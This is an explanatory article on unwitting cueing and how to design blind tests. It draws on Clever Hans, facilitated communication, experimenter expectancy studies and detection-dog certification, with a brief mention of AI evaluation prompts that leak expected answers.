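# Blind tests for unwitting cueing: detection dogs, facilitated communication and AI evaluation

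## What unwitting cueing is and what a blind test does

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin that appeared, in the early 1900s, to do arithmetic, read German and name musical notes. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him like a schoolchild. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911) traced those answers to small head movements that the questioners did not know they were making. Such a movement is an unwitting cue, a signal that someone gives without knowing it and that carries information about the right or expected answer.

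Fraud was the obvious suspicion but a poor explanation, because von Osten took no money and Hans also answered strangers when his master was away. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, spent two days watching for tricks. Different members watched different parts of von Osten's body, and none saw a signal. The commission reported that it had found no trickery and recommended further study. Many people took this to mean that the horse could think. Stumpf began the further study that October and put Pfungst, who worked at his institute, in charge of the experiments.

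### What Pfungst varied

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans cards with numerals, held so that nobody present could see them, and then repeated the question when the questioner knew the number. In one run, with von Osten asking, Hans tapped 14 for an 8 that nobody had seen, then tapped 8 for the same card once von Osten knew the number. To test addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number into the horse's ear, out of the other's hearing, so that only Hans could know the sum.

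| Task | Right when the questioner knew | Right when nobody present knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 tests | 8% of 49 tests |
| Finding a named word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | every time | never |

He alternated the two kinds of trial so that a tired or sulky horse could not explain the failures. The few hits in the right-hand column need no special explanation, because Hans often tapped 3 (about a sixth of his wrong answers to Pfungst were 3s) and would sometimes be right when the answer was 3.

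To find out which sense Hans was using to get information from the people around him, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders and had the questioner stand either in or out of the horse's view. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests when he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 when he could not. In another 11 tests, nobody could be sure what he had seen. He wore the blinders throughout, so discomfort cannot explain the difference. These figures are easy to confuse with those for whether the questioner knew the answer. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, for example, gives 89% and 6% as the scores when von Osten did and did not know the answer.

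An earlier attempt with smaller blinders had nearly led to the opposite conclusion. Hans strained to look round them, and in 39 of 108 tests Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had succeeded. Hans got 72% of those doubtful tests right. Von Osten counted them as tests in which the horse could not see, which made it seem that Hans hardly needed to see.

Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture. After asking a question, the questioner bent the head and trunk slightly forward to look at the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and the head came up with a tiny jerk. Hans then drew his foot back. Pfungst put von Osten's jerk at a fifth of a millimetre at most. Pfungst confirmed the finding by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.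 Hans also started tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note without having asked anything.

Nor was this a peculiarity of von Osten's. In the laboratory Pfungst played the part of the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of movement when he reached it, and none of them worked out what he was looking for. (Psychologists call movement of this sort, produced by a thought or expectation without any sense of having made it, ideomotor action.)

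### The kinds of trial

An open condition is a trial in which the person working with the subject knows the answer. That person was the questioner in Hans's case, and may be a dog's handler or the evaluator of an AI system in others. Success in an open trial is almost no evidence of where the answer came from, because a horse could get it right either by adding or by watching the questioner's head. Open trials are useful as a baseline. Hans's success in them rules out the possibility that he was unwell, unwilling or unable to tap the number, and without it his failures in other conditions would mean much less.

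In a double-blind test, nobody who is present or who scores the results knows the answer. Pfungst set out beforehand what each result would mean. If Hans had succeeded when nobody present knew the answer, nobody there could have supplied it, and von Osten would have been right. Failure meant that the horse depended on some stimulus from the questioner or the surroundings. It did not show which stimulus, so Pfungst also needed the blinders.

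A single-blind test keeps the answer from the handler or questioner while someone else present knows it. This rules out the questioner as the source of cues, but not the other people present. Often their knowledge made no difference. Hans got only 2 problems out of 21 right when about twenty onlookers knew the answers and Pfungst alone did not. But in a calendar test he named the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, and his keeper, who was standing by, turned out to have known those four. Hans failed on more distant dates, which the keeper could not work out.

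The September commission may have been misled in the same way. A zoologist named Schillings, one of the horse's regular questioners, gave Hans a number and left. Von Osten, who didn't know the number, then came in and asked for a calculation with it. Hans mostly failed the calculation but tapped the original number, as if he remembered it. Other people who had heard the number may still have been there, and Pfungst suggested, without claiming to be sure, that one of them had cued the horse.

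A blank trial contains nothing to find, so the right response is no response. Pfungst describes a trial in which Hans, who also fetched coloured cloths on request, had only blue and green ones to choose from. When asked where the black, orange and yellow cloths were, Hans shook his head, his sign for "no", but when told to bring them, he regularly brought a blue one. A card showing 0 was a similar test of his tapping, because he was supposed to shake his head for zero instead of tapping. When the questioner did not know the card showed 0, Hans always tapped, because the questioner expected taps and leaned forward to watch for them, which was the signal to start. Blank trials show whether a subject merely responds whenever someone expects a response, which may go undetected if every trial has a target.

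The false-information condition goes further by giving a wrong answer to the person who could cue the subject. A cued response will then match the wrong answer, and the subject's own response will not. Pfungst came close to this when he asked Hans how many angles a hexagon has while thinking of 6, then of 2, then of 27. Hans tapped 6, 2 and 27. Pfungst and Stumpf also stood side by side thinking of different numbers. When Stumpf thought of 5 and Pfungst of 8, the horse tapped 8; when Stumpf thought of 7 and Pfungst of 4, it tapped 4. In all ten such tests Hans tapped the number of Pfungst, to whom he was more accustomed.

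This is better evidence than a failure in a blind test, because a wrong answer there might come from confusion. The horse's admirers explained such failures in a similar way, saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, lost respect for him and played about. That does not explain the hexagon, where the questioner was not ignorant and Hans tapped the number the questioner had in mind instead of the right one.

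Pfungst knew how many angles a hexagon has, whereas in a strict version of the test the questioner would sincerely believe the wrong answer. There was also contrary testimony from Count zu Castell, a member of the September commission, who recalled that Hans had answered him correctly when he was himself momentarily mistaken. Had that happened under controlled conditions, it would have been a serious difficulty for the cueing explanation. But the count was recalling informal sessions, and Stumpf held that reports from memory, with no record of the conditions, prove nothing.

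### Detection dogs and facilitated communication

A detection dog searches for a target odour, such as that of a drug or of bed bugs. When it finds the odour, it gives an alert, which is a fixed behaviour it has been taught, such as sitting or barking. The handler watches for the alert and declares a find, and other people act on that declaration. If the handler knows or guesses where the target is, the dog may respond to the handler instead of the odour, or the handler may mistake other behaviour for an alert. *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*, an article by a professional trainer in the IAABC Foundation Journal, describes how a handler who knows the hiding place can walk quickly past the empty containers, stop near the full one and turn shoulders, hips and toes towards it.

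Facilitated communication is a method for people who speak little or not at all. A helper, the facilitator, supports the person's hand or arm while the person points to letters on a display or keyboard to spell out a message. Rosemary Crossley of Australia invented the method. In an opinion piece for MS NOW, a clinician who later tested facilitated messages for the courts recalled hearing her tell a 1990 conference in Stockholm that it could reveal hidden language and literacy. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, had seen her work in Melbourne and did most to spread the method in the United States from about 1990. In later variants, the best known being the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper generally holds up a letter board for the person to point to instead of supporting the hand or arm. This removes one way the helper could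 steer the spelling, but the helper still controls the board and remains in view.

### Whose knowledge produced the answer?

A blind test is used to find out whose knowledge determines the content of an answer, whether the answer is a horse's taps, a dog's alert or a typed sentence. Whoever has that knowledge is the answer's author in the sense used here. A facilitated message may be typed with a disabled person's finger and still have the facilitator as its author. The same question arises for an AI system when the wording of a prompt reveals the answer that the evaluator expects. People tend to confuse this question with two others, and the case of Hans helps separate them.

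One is whether the helper is honest. Pfungst concluded that von Osten had deceived himself, and the evidence is fairly good. Von Osten was astonished when Hans failed with the blinders on, and flew into a rage at the horse, but by the next day he believed in its intelligence as firmly as ever. Pfungst himself had given the signals for some time before he noticed them, and he noticed them in von Osten first. The finding did not depend on von Osten's character, however. Stumpf pointed out in his introduction to the book that if von Osten had secretly trained Hans to respond to the movements, they would still control the tapping. The September commission had good grounds for thinking von Osten honest, but this was no evidence that his horse could count. A helper's sincerity is no better as evidence in facilitated communication. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator whom the clinician cites in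 MS NOW, holds that a well-meaning facilitator can be completely unaware of being the author.

The other question is whether the subject has any ability of its own. Hans plainly had one, since he could see movements that a circus manager looking for tricks had missed. The two investigators did not quite agree on whether he could have learned to think in some other way. Stumpf argued that if four years of such patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this confirmed the old view that animals are incapable of it, at least as far up the scale as hoofed mammals. Pfungst, who was more careful, thought that Hans had weakened the case for thinking animals. But he warned against generalising from one domesticated horse that had spent its life in confinement, and he would not rule out traces of conceptual thought in the animals nearest to man.

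It is better to interpret blind tests as cautiously as Pfungst did. His tests showed that particular answers, given under particular conditions, were not the horse's own. A claim about what a horse could ever do needs a separate argument. A dog that alerts on its handler's cue may still have an excellent nose. A person whose facilitated messages turn out to be the facilitator's may still understand much of what is said around them, but a different test is needed to find out.

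## Finding out how the answer could reach the subject

A blind test removes only the cues that its designer thought of. In Pfungst's calendar test, the questioner didn't know the answers, but the horse still got four dates right because its keeper knew them. So the first step in designing a test is to write down who knows the answer, when they learn it, and how it could get from them to the result.

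The list should include objects as well as people with no official part in the test, such as whoever hid the target or a parent sitting in the corner. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs whose performance dropped sharply. Guest and colleagues traced the drop to how the urine samples were prepared. During their initial training, the dogs had been using whether someone had put a dipstick in a sample as a clue. Keeping the handlers ignorant of the answer would not have removed this clue, because it came from the samples.

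### Three points of entry

People who know the answer can distort a result at three points. They may steer the subject while it is responding, misread the response when observing it, or select or score the results in favour of the expected answer when keeping the record.

In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) misled handlers about where a scent was and recorded many false alerts, which are declared finds where there is no target. They offer three explanations, any of which could produce a false alert. The dog may have really alerted in response to a cue from the handler, which is steering. The handler may have believed he saw an alert when the dog had done something else, which is misreading. Or the handler may have called an alert regardless of what the dog did, which is a fault in the record.

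A handler may report an alert because the dog followed his cue, because he mistakenly thought the dog sat down, or because he had already made up his mind. The score sheet looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Training a dog to ignore its handler helps only if the dog was following a cue. A video would show whether the dog sat down, but if it didn't, the video could not show whether the handler was mistaken or had already made up his mind.

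Misreading a dog is a normal hazard for handlers. Those interviewed for *Insights from the field* said that a dog's responses can be subtle or ambiguous, and that they have to make judgement calls based on their experience with that dog. *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings* separated the dog's errors from the handler's by having two experimenters independently review video of each field search. They counted an alert if the dog sat, or stood and stared for two seconds. They recorded the handler's calls separately, and if the handler had kept the dog from ever reaching the sample, they counted this as the handler's error. But one of them still missed a false alert that was clear when the film was reviewed. A reviewer who knows where the target is could also misread the video, so the reviewer belongs on the list.

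### Movements that people do not know they make

Steering is the hardest of the three to believe in, because it requires people to move without knowing it. The physicist Michael Faraday demonstrated such movements during the fashion for table-turning, in which people sat with their hands on a table and waited for it to move. He suspected that their hands were moving the table. In a letter to *The Times* of 28 June 1853, he reported that people had attributed the effect to electricity, magnetism, the rotation of the earth and the devil.

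He first put a bundle of materials, including sandpaper, glass, clay and tinfoil, under the hands of a table-turner. The table moved as before, so nobody could later object that his apparatus had blocked the power. He then laid a card on the table so that it could slide, and attached it to the short arm of a lever that pivoted on the table. The long arm served as a pointer. Suppose the sitters wanted the table to go left. If the table moved first, it would carry the pivot left and the pointer would go left. If the hands moved first, they would push the card left and the pointer would go right.

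When the sitters could not see the pointer, it wavered, although they believed they were pressing straight down. Their hands were pushing in the direction they wished the table to go, even if it stayed still. Faraday thought this push grew as their fingers became stiff and numb, until it was enough to move the table. When they could see the pointer, it stayed steady and the table stopped turning, even though they kept trying until they were worn out. His letter does not give the number of sitters or trials. Still, a force in the table should act whether or not anyone is looking at a pointer, whereas people who can see their own error can correct it. Facilitators have no pointer to show them that they are pushing.

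Emiko Kezuka measured a similar push between two people in *The Role of Touch in Facilitated Communication* (1997). Her main subject was J, an autistic girl whose mother had supported her typing for more than six years. According to *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing*, an article on a website critical of the method, J had produced poetry, essays and arithmetic this way. She could press keys unaided but had never typed a message on her own.

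Kezuka had J and her mother play a telepathy game in which J typed the number and suit of a playing card. A plastic rod connected J's little finger to her mother's hand, and a strain gauge on the rod measured the force between them. J's answers were correct when her mother could see the card. The force held J's finger back when it was about to leave the right key, and drew it back when it had gone too far.

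Slowed video showed J's finger making several quick movements above the keyboard before it dropped, apparently in response to slight changes in force. She also shifted her body, apparently to get the full weight of her mother's hand on her shoulder. Kezuka therefore thought that the helper's unconscious movements were only half of the explanation. The other half was conditioning, in which the helper rewards the responses she wants and a signal that starts as an obvious tug can shrink with practice until nobody notices it. This would explain why J answered almost at once with familiar kinds of support and resisted a new one.

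J was one girl, and her mother had worked out the technique for herself, so Kezuka also tested people without disabilities. *Controlled Studies*, a summary on the same website, reports that 32 of them gave more correct answers with contact than without, and improved with practice. In another experiment, with seven people, answers through the rod were more accurate when they could not see than when they could, so touch was enough. Some said that their hand felt heavy as it passed the right answer. Kezuka concludes in the abstract, which Behaviorist Book Club reproduces, that any message could appear to come from an autistic child regardless of what the child knew. The measurements support this as a claim about what a facilitator can do, but finding out who wrote a particular message still requires testing that pair.

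Novice facilitators can also supply the answers unwittingly. Burgess, Kirsch, Shane and colleagues (1998), in *Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response*, taught 40 college students the method with a commercial training video. The students then facilitated a woman whom the researchers described as developmentally disabled and unable to speak, but who was playing a part for the experimenters. All 40 students attributed their answers at least partly to her, and most attributed them entirely to her. Yet 89% produced answers that matched information the researchers had given them, most of which the woman did not know. Telling students about the controversy over the method made no difference.

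The students who did this most also tended to move a pendulum more by thinking about it, which is a standard test of ideomotor action. This is some evidence that the two have a common cause. But a tremor is enough to move a pendulum, so the test doesn't show that ideomotor action can produce whole essays, as facilitators do.

### Why the mover credits someone else

Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow argued in *Clever Hands* (2003) that ideomotor movements tend to be small and seldom account for long actions with many steps. They proposed that facilitators type by the same processes as anyone else but misjudge who did the typing. If so, an explanation has to cover both how the facilitator's knowledge gets into the answer and why the facilitator credits the other person with it.

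Their first two experiments tested only whether students' own knowledge affected their answers. Students heard yes/no questions, some easy ("Does a triangle have 3 sides?") and some hard, and had to answer as randomly as they could. In the other three, students had to sense the answers of a partner, whose fingers usually rested on top of theirs. The partner was a confederate who never heard the questions and had no influence on the answers. Afterwards, the students estimated how much of the influence had been the partner's.

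| Experiment | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Influence credited to the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 64 students answer at random | 82% | 54% | no partner |
| 2: 60 students do the same, some with a prize on offer | 65% | 54% | no partner |
| 3: 19 students "read" a partner's fingers | 87% | 60% | 36% |
| 4: 66 students do so after a film for or against facilitation | 82% | 51% | 41% after the film for, 24% after the film against |
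| 5: 70 students, with or without touch | 93% | 55% | 43% with touch, 32% without |

Random answers to yes/no questions should be right about half the time, and the students' answers to the hard questions roughly were. On the easy questions, their knowledge still influenced their answers. The second experiment offered some students a chance to win $50 for giving the most random answers. Their answers were no more random than anyone else's, but they thought they had done better. They guessed that 52% of their answers were correct, when 64% were. This casts doubt on the usual instruction to facilitators to take care not to influence the message, because trying harder may only make people more confident that they have succeeded.

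Facilitators don't notice their own influence because they have only weak clues to who is acting. Wegner and colleagues describe three clues by which people normally recognise an action as their own: seeing whose body moved, feeling sensations from their own muscles and joints, and having thought of the action just before. When two hands move together, the facilitator can't tell by sight whose movement it was. Sensations from muscles and joints are surprisingly faint, and what a person sees or hears easily overrides them. A facilitator who thinks of a word just before it appears can take this as following the other person's meaning. When the clues are this weak, people rely on their beliefs about who could have acted.

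The fourth experiment tested this by changing the belief. Students who had seen the favourable film gave the partner more credit and were more willing to agree that they had felt a pulse from the partner's finger just before they responded. The film had no effect on how many questions they got right. In all three experiments with a partner, the number of right answers was not reliably related to how much credit the partner got.

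A facilitator's report that "it wasn't me" is mostly evidence of what she believes about the method. She cannot find out who chose the letters by searching her memory. Janyce Boynton, a former facilitator, recalls in *FC's Lesser-Known Side* that it took double-blind testing to show that she was inadvertently controlling the letters.

In the experiments with partners, the students had to guess what another student would answer, and another student would presumably know that a triangle has three sides. A right answer may therefore have been a sensible guess about the partner rather than a leak of knowledge against the student's will. In the fourth experiment, the researchers told some students that the partner was hearing the questions only subliminally. This made no difference to the results, but many of those students still assumed that the partner knew the answers. The random-answer experiments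 avoid this problem because they had no partner, but they involved only single key presses, and a spelled message takes hundreds. Wegner and colleagues suggest that a message builds up from many small decisions like these, along with some open help. Facilitators report typing the first letter of a word to get the person started, or finishing a word once they have the gist. *Can facilitators NOT cue their clients, even if they wanted to?* adds that facilitators are doing several things at once and may not be attending to their own hands.

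### Expectation in handling and scoring

People who never touch the subject's hand can still affect the result through what they expect. Psychologists call this an expectancy effect. The best-known demonstration is *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (Rosenthal and Fode, 1963). According to Rosenthal's summary, 12 psychology students each got five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students were told that their rats came from stock bred to be good at mazes, and the other six that theirs would be poor at them for genetic reasons.

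The "bright" rats learned better. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment*, Rosenthal (1963) puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at about 1 in 100, and at 2 in 100 for a second, similar rat study. All the students wanted their rats to do well, because they could then finish and move on to the next experiment, but those who expected dull rats still got worse results. When Rosenthal explained the trick at the end of one of the studies, the students with "dull" rats found it very interesting that he had fooled the others, but insisted that their own rat was "obviously really dull".

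The difference between Rosenthal's rats could have arisen in their behaviour or in the students' records. Rosenthal found few errors of recording and arithmetic across his studies, though the more biased experimenters tended to make more and larger errors in favour of their hypothesis. He caught some cheating, but it mostly worked against the effect, as when students prodded rats they believed to be dull. He concluded that neither explained the results, which leaves the handling of the animals as the likely cause. However, checking figures cannot reveal whether a student was too generous in judging what a rat did, such as whether a hesitating rat had already chosen. Because the same student taught the rat and recorded its performance, the study cannot fully separate the student's influence on the rat from misreading of its behaviour.

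Rosenthal found similar effects with people. In three experiments, 30 experimenters read identical instructions to about 375 subjects, who rated faces for success or failure. Every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than any who expected low ones. Rosenthal mentions that a thesis by Ursula Ekren, which used eight experimenters and an intelligence-test task, did not find the effect, though he doubted whether her experimenters had picked up the expectations she meant to give them.

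In another of his experiments, twelve experimenters each tested six subjects. For some experimenters, the first two subjects were accomplices who gave either the expected results or the opposite. The four genuine subjects who followed tended to give results in the same direction as the accomplices. An experimenter who starts without a strong expectation can therefore form one from the early trials, which is a reason to withhold the scores until the test is over.

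### A table for the test designer

The list can now go into a table with a row for each path. One way to fill it in is to ask how one would pass on the answer deliberately, since many of those methods also work by accident. For a dog searching a row of containers, it might look like this:

| Who knows | Path | Point of entry | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler, who saw or guessed the place | Slows down, turns or tightens the lead near the target | Steering | Someone else places targets at random, and the handler never learns where or how many |
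| Person who hid the target | Watches the right container, or talks to the handler | Steering | This person leaves before the handler arrives and stays away |
| Nobody | The target container smells of gloves, tape or extra handling | Steering | Prepare and handle all containers in the same way |
| Handler | Takes a pause for an alert, or calls one regardless | Misreading or scoring | Keep the place from the handler, define an alert in advance, and have a reviewer who does not know the place judge the video |
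| Handler who hears the score after each run | Works out a pattern in the hiding places | Steering or misreading | Withhold all scores until the end |
| Scorer with the answer sheet | Drops bad runs or forgives near misses | Scoring | Fix the number of runs and the scoring rules first, and record every call before opening the sheet |

Kezuka's force measurements do not apply directly to a letter board held in the air, but she also recorded visual cues. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* lists these as moving fingers, a wavering head, and eyes that stopped near the right answer.

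| Who knows | Path | Point of entry | Control that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator, who saw the picture or heard the question | Shifts or tilts the board to bring a letter under the finger | Steering | Show the picture to the person alone, while the facilitator is out of the room |
| Facilitator | Looks at the letter, moves the head, or changes tone when prompting | Steering | The same; fixing the board to a stand stops only the movement of the board |
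| Parent or teacher in the room | Nods, leans forward or breathes out at the right letter | Steering | Keep the answer from everyone in the room |
| Facilitator who calls out the letters | Hears the expected word coming and takes a point between two letters as the one that fits | Misreading | Film the finger and the board, and have someone who does not know the answer write down the letters |
| Whoever keeps the transcript | Leaves out failed sessions, or accepts a loose match | Scoring | Count every trial, and have a scorer match answers to pictures without knowing which picture went with which trial |

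## Testing a detection dog and its handler

Most tests of detection dogs are single-blind, according to Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues (2020) in *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research*. In these tests, the evaluator knows where the target is, sets up the search and tells the handler whether each alert is right. Lazarowski and colleagues warn that the evaluator's behaviour can reveal the location to the dog and the handler. They add that nobody knows the answer on a real search, so only a double-blind test resembles the work.

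*Double-Blind Assessment*, published by NIST, the US standards agency, reproduces the definition in ANSI/ASB 092, the US standard for training and certifying explosive-detection dogs. In a double-blind assessment, neither the assessor nor the handler knows where the target odour is, or whether there is one at all. A handler who knows that every search contains a target has part of the answer without being cued. The definition covers only the assessor and the handler, so it would allow the person who hid the explosives to stay and watch. This is unwise because that person could unwittingly cue the dog or the handler, as Hans's keeper cued his horse.

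### Running a double-blind search

The first step is to choose at random how many targets to hide and where. Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed a double-blind test that the Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association uses to certify teams. NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) reports that he spends hours beforehand rolling dice to decide which suitcases or cars will contain drugs. People who pick hiding places themselves tend to fall into patterns, which a handler who comes back every year can learn to guess.

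Sometimes the dice leave every car empty, even for several searches in a row. Helfers recalled that some new teams failed such a run. He thought the handlers could not stop expecting drugs somewhere, so they kept taking the dog round the car and perhaps saw something that wasn't there.

In many certification tests, handlers know how much there is to find. The published rules for the United States Police Canine Association (USPCA) explosives test require a team to find five of six hides. One option in the Washington State Criminal Justice Training Commission's *Scoresheet for Narcotic Detection Dog Team Canine Performance Standards* (2024) requires nine of ten. A handler who knows there are six hides knows to keep searching after finding four and to stop after finding all six.

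The designer then adds distractors, odours the dog should ignore. These can include food and perfume, but the most useful are things that trainers handle along with the targets. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) found that dogs gave the most false alerts to Sharpie marker pens and anti-static bags. Trainers use the pens to label training samples and the bags to store explosives. A dog may therefore learn the smell of the ink as part of the target, much as the medical dogs learned to use the dipstick. If only the containers with explosives have labels, a dog searching for ink will find every target.

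Empty containers need the same care. Among the blank items in that study, the empty devices that normally hold odour samples drew the most false alerts. Dogs that train with these devices may associate their smell with a reward. But a handler interviewed for *Insights from the field* gave the opposite explanation, that her dog alerted because the device was unfamiliar.

Dogs can also leave clues for each other. *Comparing narcotics detection canine accuracy across breeds* notes that a dog leaves scent in a room it has searched, which can show the next dog where it alerted, rightly or wrongly. Handlers in *Insights from the field* suggested setting up several similar rooms so that fewer dogs would search each one.

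The evaluator must not know the answer either. In *The benefits of randomized double blind testing for detector dogs* (Pest Management Professional), David Latimer, a trainer who founded a dog-testing organisation, lists some of the ways evaluators reveal the answer. They may stand in the doorway until the handler has found the target, gasp slightly when the dog gets close, or sigh with relief when it leaves a blank spot without alerting. Helfers watches his own tests through a partly masked window.

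*Key considerations for the experimental training and evaluation of cancer odour detection* describes stricter precautions in a trial with dogs trained to detect prostate cancer. Each row of four urine samples contained one from a cancer patient, and a remotely generated list of random numbers determined that sample's position. The urine collection centre prepared the rows from this list, which neither the handler nor the investigator saw. The investigator set out the samples, went out of sight in another room and called "ready" before the handler and dog came in.

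Washington's scoresheet instead deducts points from handlers for "negative cueing". This may discourage obvious signals, but it relies on an evaluator noticing the cues, and the commission that watched von Osten missed his.

Rewarding the dog is the most awkward part of a double-blind test, because dogs work for a ball or food and nobody present knows whether the dog has earned it. Lazarowski and colleagues say that working teams often prefer single-blind tests because the handler can reward a correct alert at once.

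If nobody present knows where the target is, the handler cannot tell whether an alert deserves a reward. In the certification test that *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* describes, the evaluators did not know where the wildlife samples were, so they checked for one when a dog alerted. The prostate cancer trial instead rewarded every choice. *Exploring canine's olfactive threshold in artificial urine for medical detection* did the same in its double-blind sessions, whereas in its single-blind sessions an operator in the next room signalled to the handler through a window. Rewarding every choice does not reveal which choices are correct, but it also rewards mistakes, so it suits a short test better than regular training. Latimer advises skipping the reward. A dog that is used to being rewarded only some of the time will not be discouraged, and the handler can bring it back after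 the test to correct any reward given in error.

Whichever method the tester chooses, the handler should declare the alert before anyone checks the spot or reaches for the ball. A British government guidance note in NPSA's *CPNI canine detection all documents* explains why. A dog approaching a training sample notices its handler getting a tennis ball ready, so it tries its trained freeze and gets the ball. After a few repetitions, the dog freezes whenever it sees or hears the handler preparing the ball.

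The score should include both the targets found and the false alerts. Of the three sites where Karpinsky and colleagues tested dogs, the second had the highest rates of both correct and false alerts. The researchers suggest that the teams there may have been readier to call an alert. Anyone who counted only the finds would have concluded that these dogs had a better sense of smell.

A false-alert rate also depends on what it is a percentage of. Karpinsky and colleagues divided the number of false alerts by the number of blanks and distractors. Other researchers count the share of teams that made at least one false alert in a room. A team with a 10% chance of a false alert at each item has a 65% chance of at least one in a room with ten such items, so the same performance can look much worse by the second measure.

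### What handlers' expectations do

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer ran the best-known experiment on handlers' expectations. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, 18 teams trained to find drugs, explosives or both each completed two sets of four short searches. None of the searches contained a target, so every alert was false. The four conditions were:

| Search | What was there | What it was meant to influence |
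|---|---|---|
| Control | No marker and no decoy | Nothing |
| Marker | Paper that, the researchers falsely said, showed where the scent was | The handler |
| Decoy | Hidden food or a toy | The dog, whose interest might then persuade the handler |
| Both | Paper at the place of the decoy | The handler and the dog |

The handlers reported 225 alerts in 144 searches, or about three for every two searches. The average number was similar in all four conditions, but in searches with a marker, handlers reported more alerts at the marked spot than elsewhere. Searches with no alerts were more common when there was no marker. Handlers also reported more alerts at the paper markers than at the sausage and tennis balls used as decoys, according to a passage from the study in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*.

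The markers mostly changed where the alerts fell, not how many there were. People often summarise the study as showing that dogs gave more false alerts when handlers believed there was a scent, and the university's press release (UC Davis, 2011) gives that impression. Expectation may still have affected the number of alerts, because handlers in a test usually expect to find something, so even the control searches were probably not free of it.

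The paper markers served as a false-information condition, and the alerts at them are strong evidence that the handlers' beliefs affected the outcome. They are much weaker evidence about the dogs, because nobody separately recorded whether the dogs gave their trained alert. The experiment also does not measure how well these teams found real targets, because it included none.

In *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020) noted that handlers at work are rarely told exactly where a target is. They therefore tested the effect of telling handlers the number of targets but not their locations, using 20 professional teams and 39 sport scent-detection teams. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third contained only plastic gloves as a distractor. About half of the handlers were told beforehand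 that there were exactly two targets and that one area was blank, while the rest were told nothing about the number.

In the blank area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams made a false alert. Whether handlers knew the number of targets made no reliable difference to these rates. But sport handlers who did not know the number spent 69 seconds longer in the blank area than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often.

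This null result is weak evidence against the earlier result, though the two are sometimes presented as conflicting. Each group had only ten professional handlers, so a difference in false alerts would have had to exceed 40 percentage points to stand out from chance. For the sport teams, it would have had to be about 30 points. More basically, the information may not have changed what the handlers believed. In a survey afterwards, both groups reported the same expectation of finding a target in the third area.

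The informed handlers had good reason to go on expecting a target. Half of the professional teams had missed the target in the first area, and about half of the sport teams had missed the one in the second. A handler who had found one target and knew there were two would naturally look for the other. DeChant and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with only the sport teams that had found both, and again saw no difference, but this left eight informed handlers and ten uninformed ones. Two of the eight still called an alert in an area they should have known was empty. Expectation does not explain those two alerts very well, and some false alerts probably start with the dog.

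The experiment improved on its predecessor by using video to measure the dogs' behaviour. When a team missed a target, the dog had usually sniffed at it for longer than at a comparable spot nearby, by about 3 seconds for sport dogs and 9.5 seconds for professional dogs. Some of these dogs had probably noticed the odour without giving an alert that the handler could read. But handlers still called the alerts, so this study, like the earlier one, doesn't show how many of the false alerts came from the dogs.

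In a second experiment on the same day, 14 of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams did one single-blind and one "double-blind" search. Accuracy was similar in both. The same judge was present for both searches and knew where the target was. She watched the single-blind search and faced a wall during the "double-blind" one. Facing the wall removed many possible cues, because she could not react to a dog she could not see, but the search was still not double-blind under the standard's definition. The experimenter in *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer* also sat in the room facing a wall, and that study correctly calls its test single-blind.

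DeChant and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was also a trained researcher who knew about unintentional cueing. Their result suggests that a careful judge can watch a search without giving much help. It does not show how much help a team would get from an evaluator who has never thought about the problem, or who wants a colleague to pass.

### Why teams do worse in double-blind certification

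Stronger evidence comes from six years of annual certification tests for narcotics dogs. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, analysed 667 first attempts and 132 second attempts by 133 teams between 2012 and 2017. The pass rates were much lower in the double-blind trials:

| Search | Single-blind | Double-blind |
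|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

The website Behaviorist Book Club, which reproduces the paper's abstract, says the drop shows that handlers had been reading the evaluators' cues. This is the website's interpretation, not a finding of the study. The loss of evaluator cues could have caused the drop, but in the double-blind trials neither the evaluators nor the handlers knew the number of targets. If handlers knew the number in the single-blind trials, as Latimer says they do in traditional certification, the loss of that knowledge could also have caused the drop.

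An invented example shows how much the number alone could matter. Suppose a team searches five cars, and we could score the dog's interest in each one. The scores follow a bell curve, with a higher average for cars with drugs than for cars without. The handler calls an alert whenever the score passes the midpoint between the two averages, which is right for 95% of cars. If any number of the cars might contain drugs, the handler has to judge each car separately, and the chance of getting all five right is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

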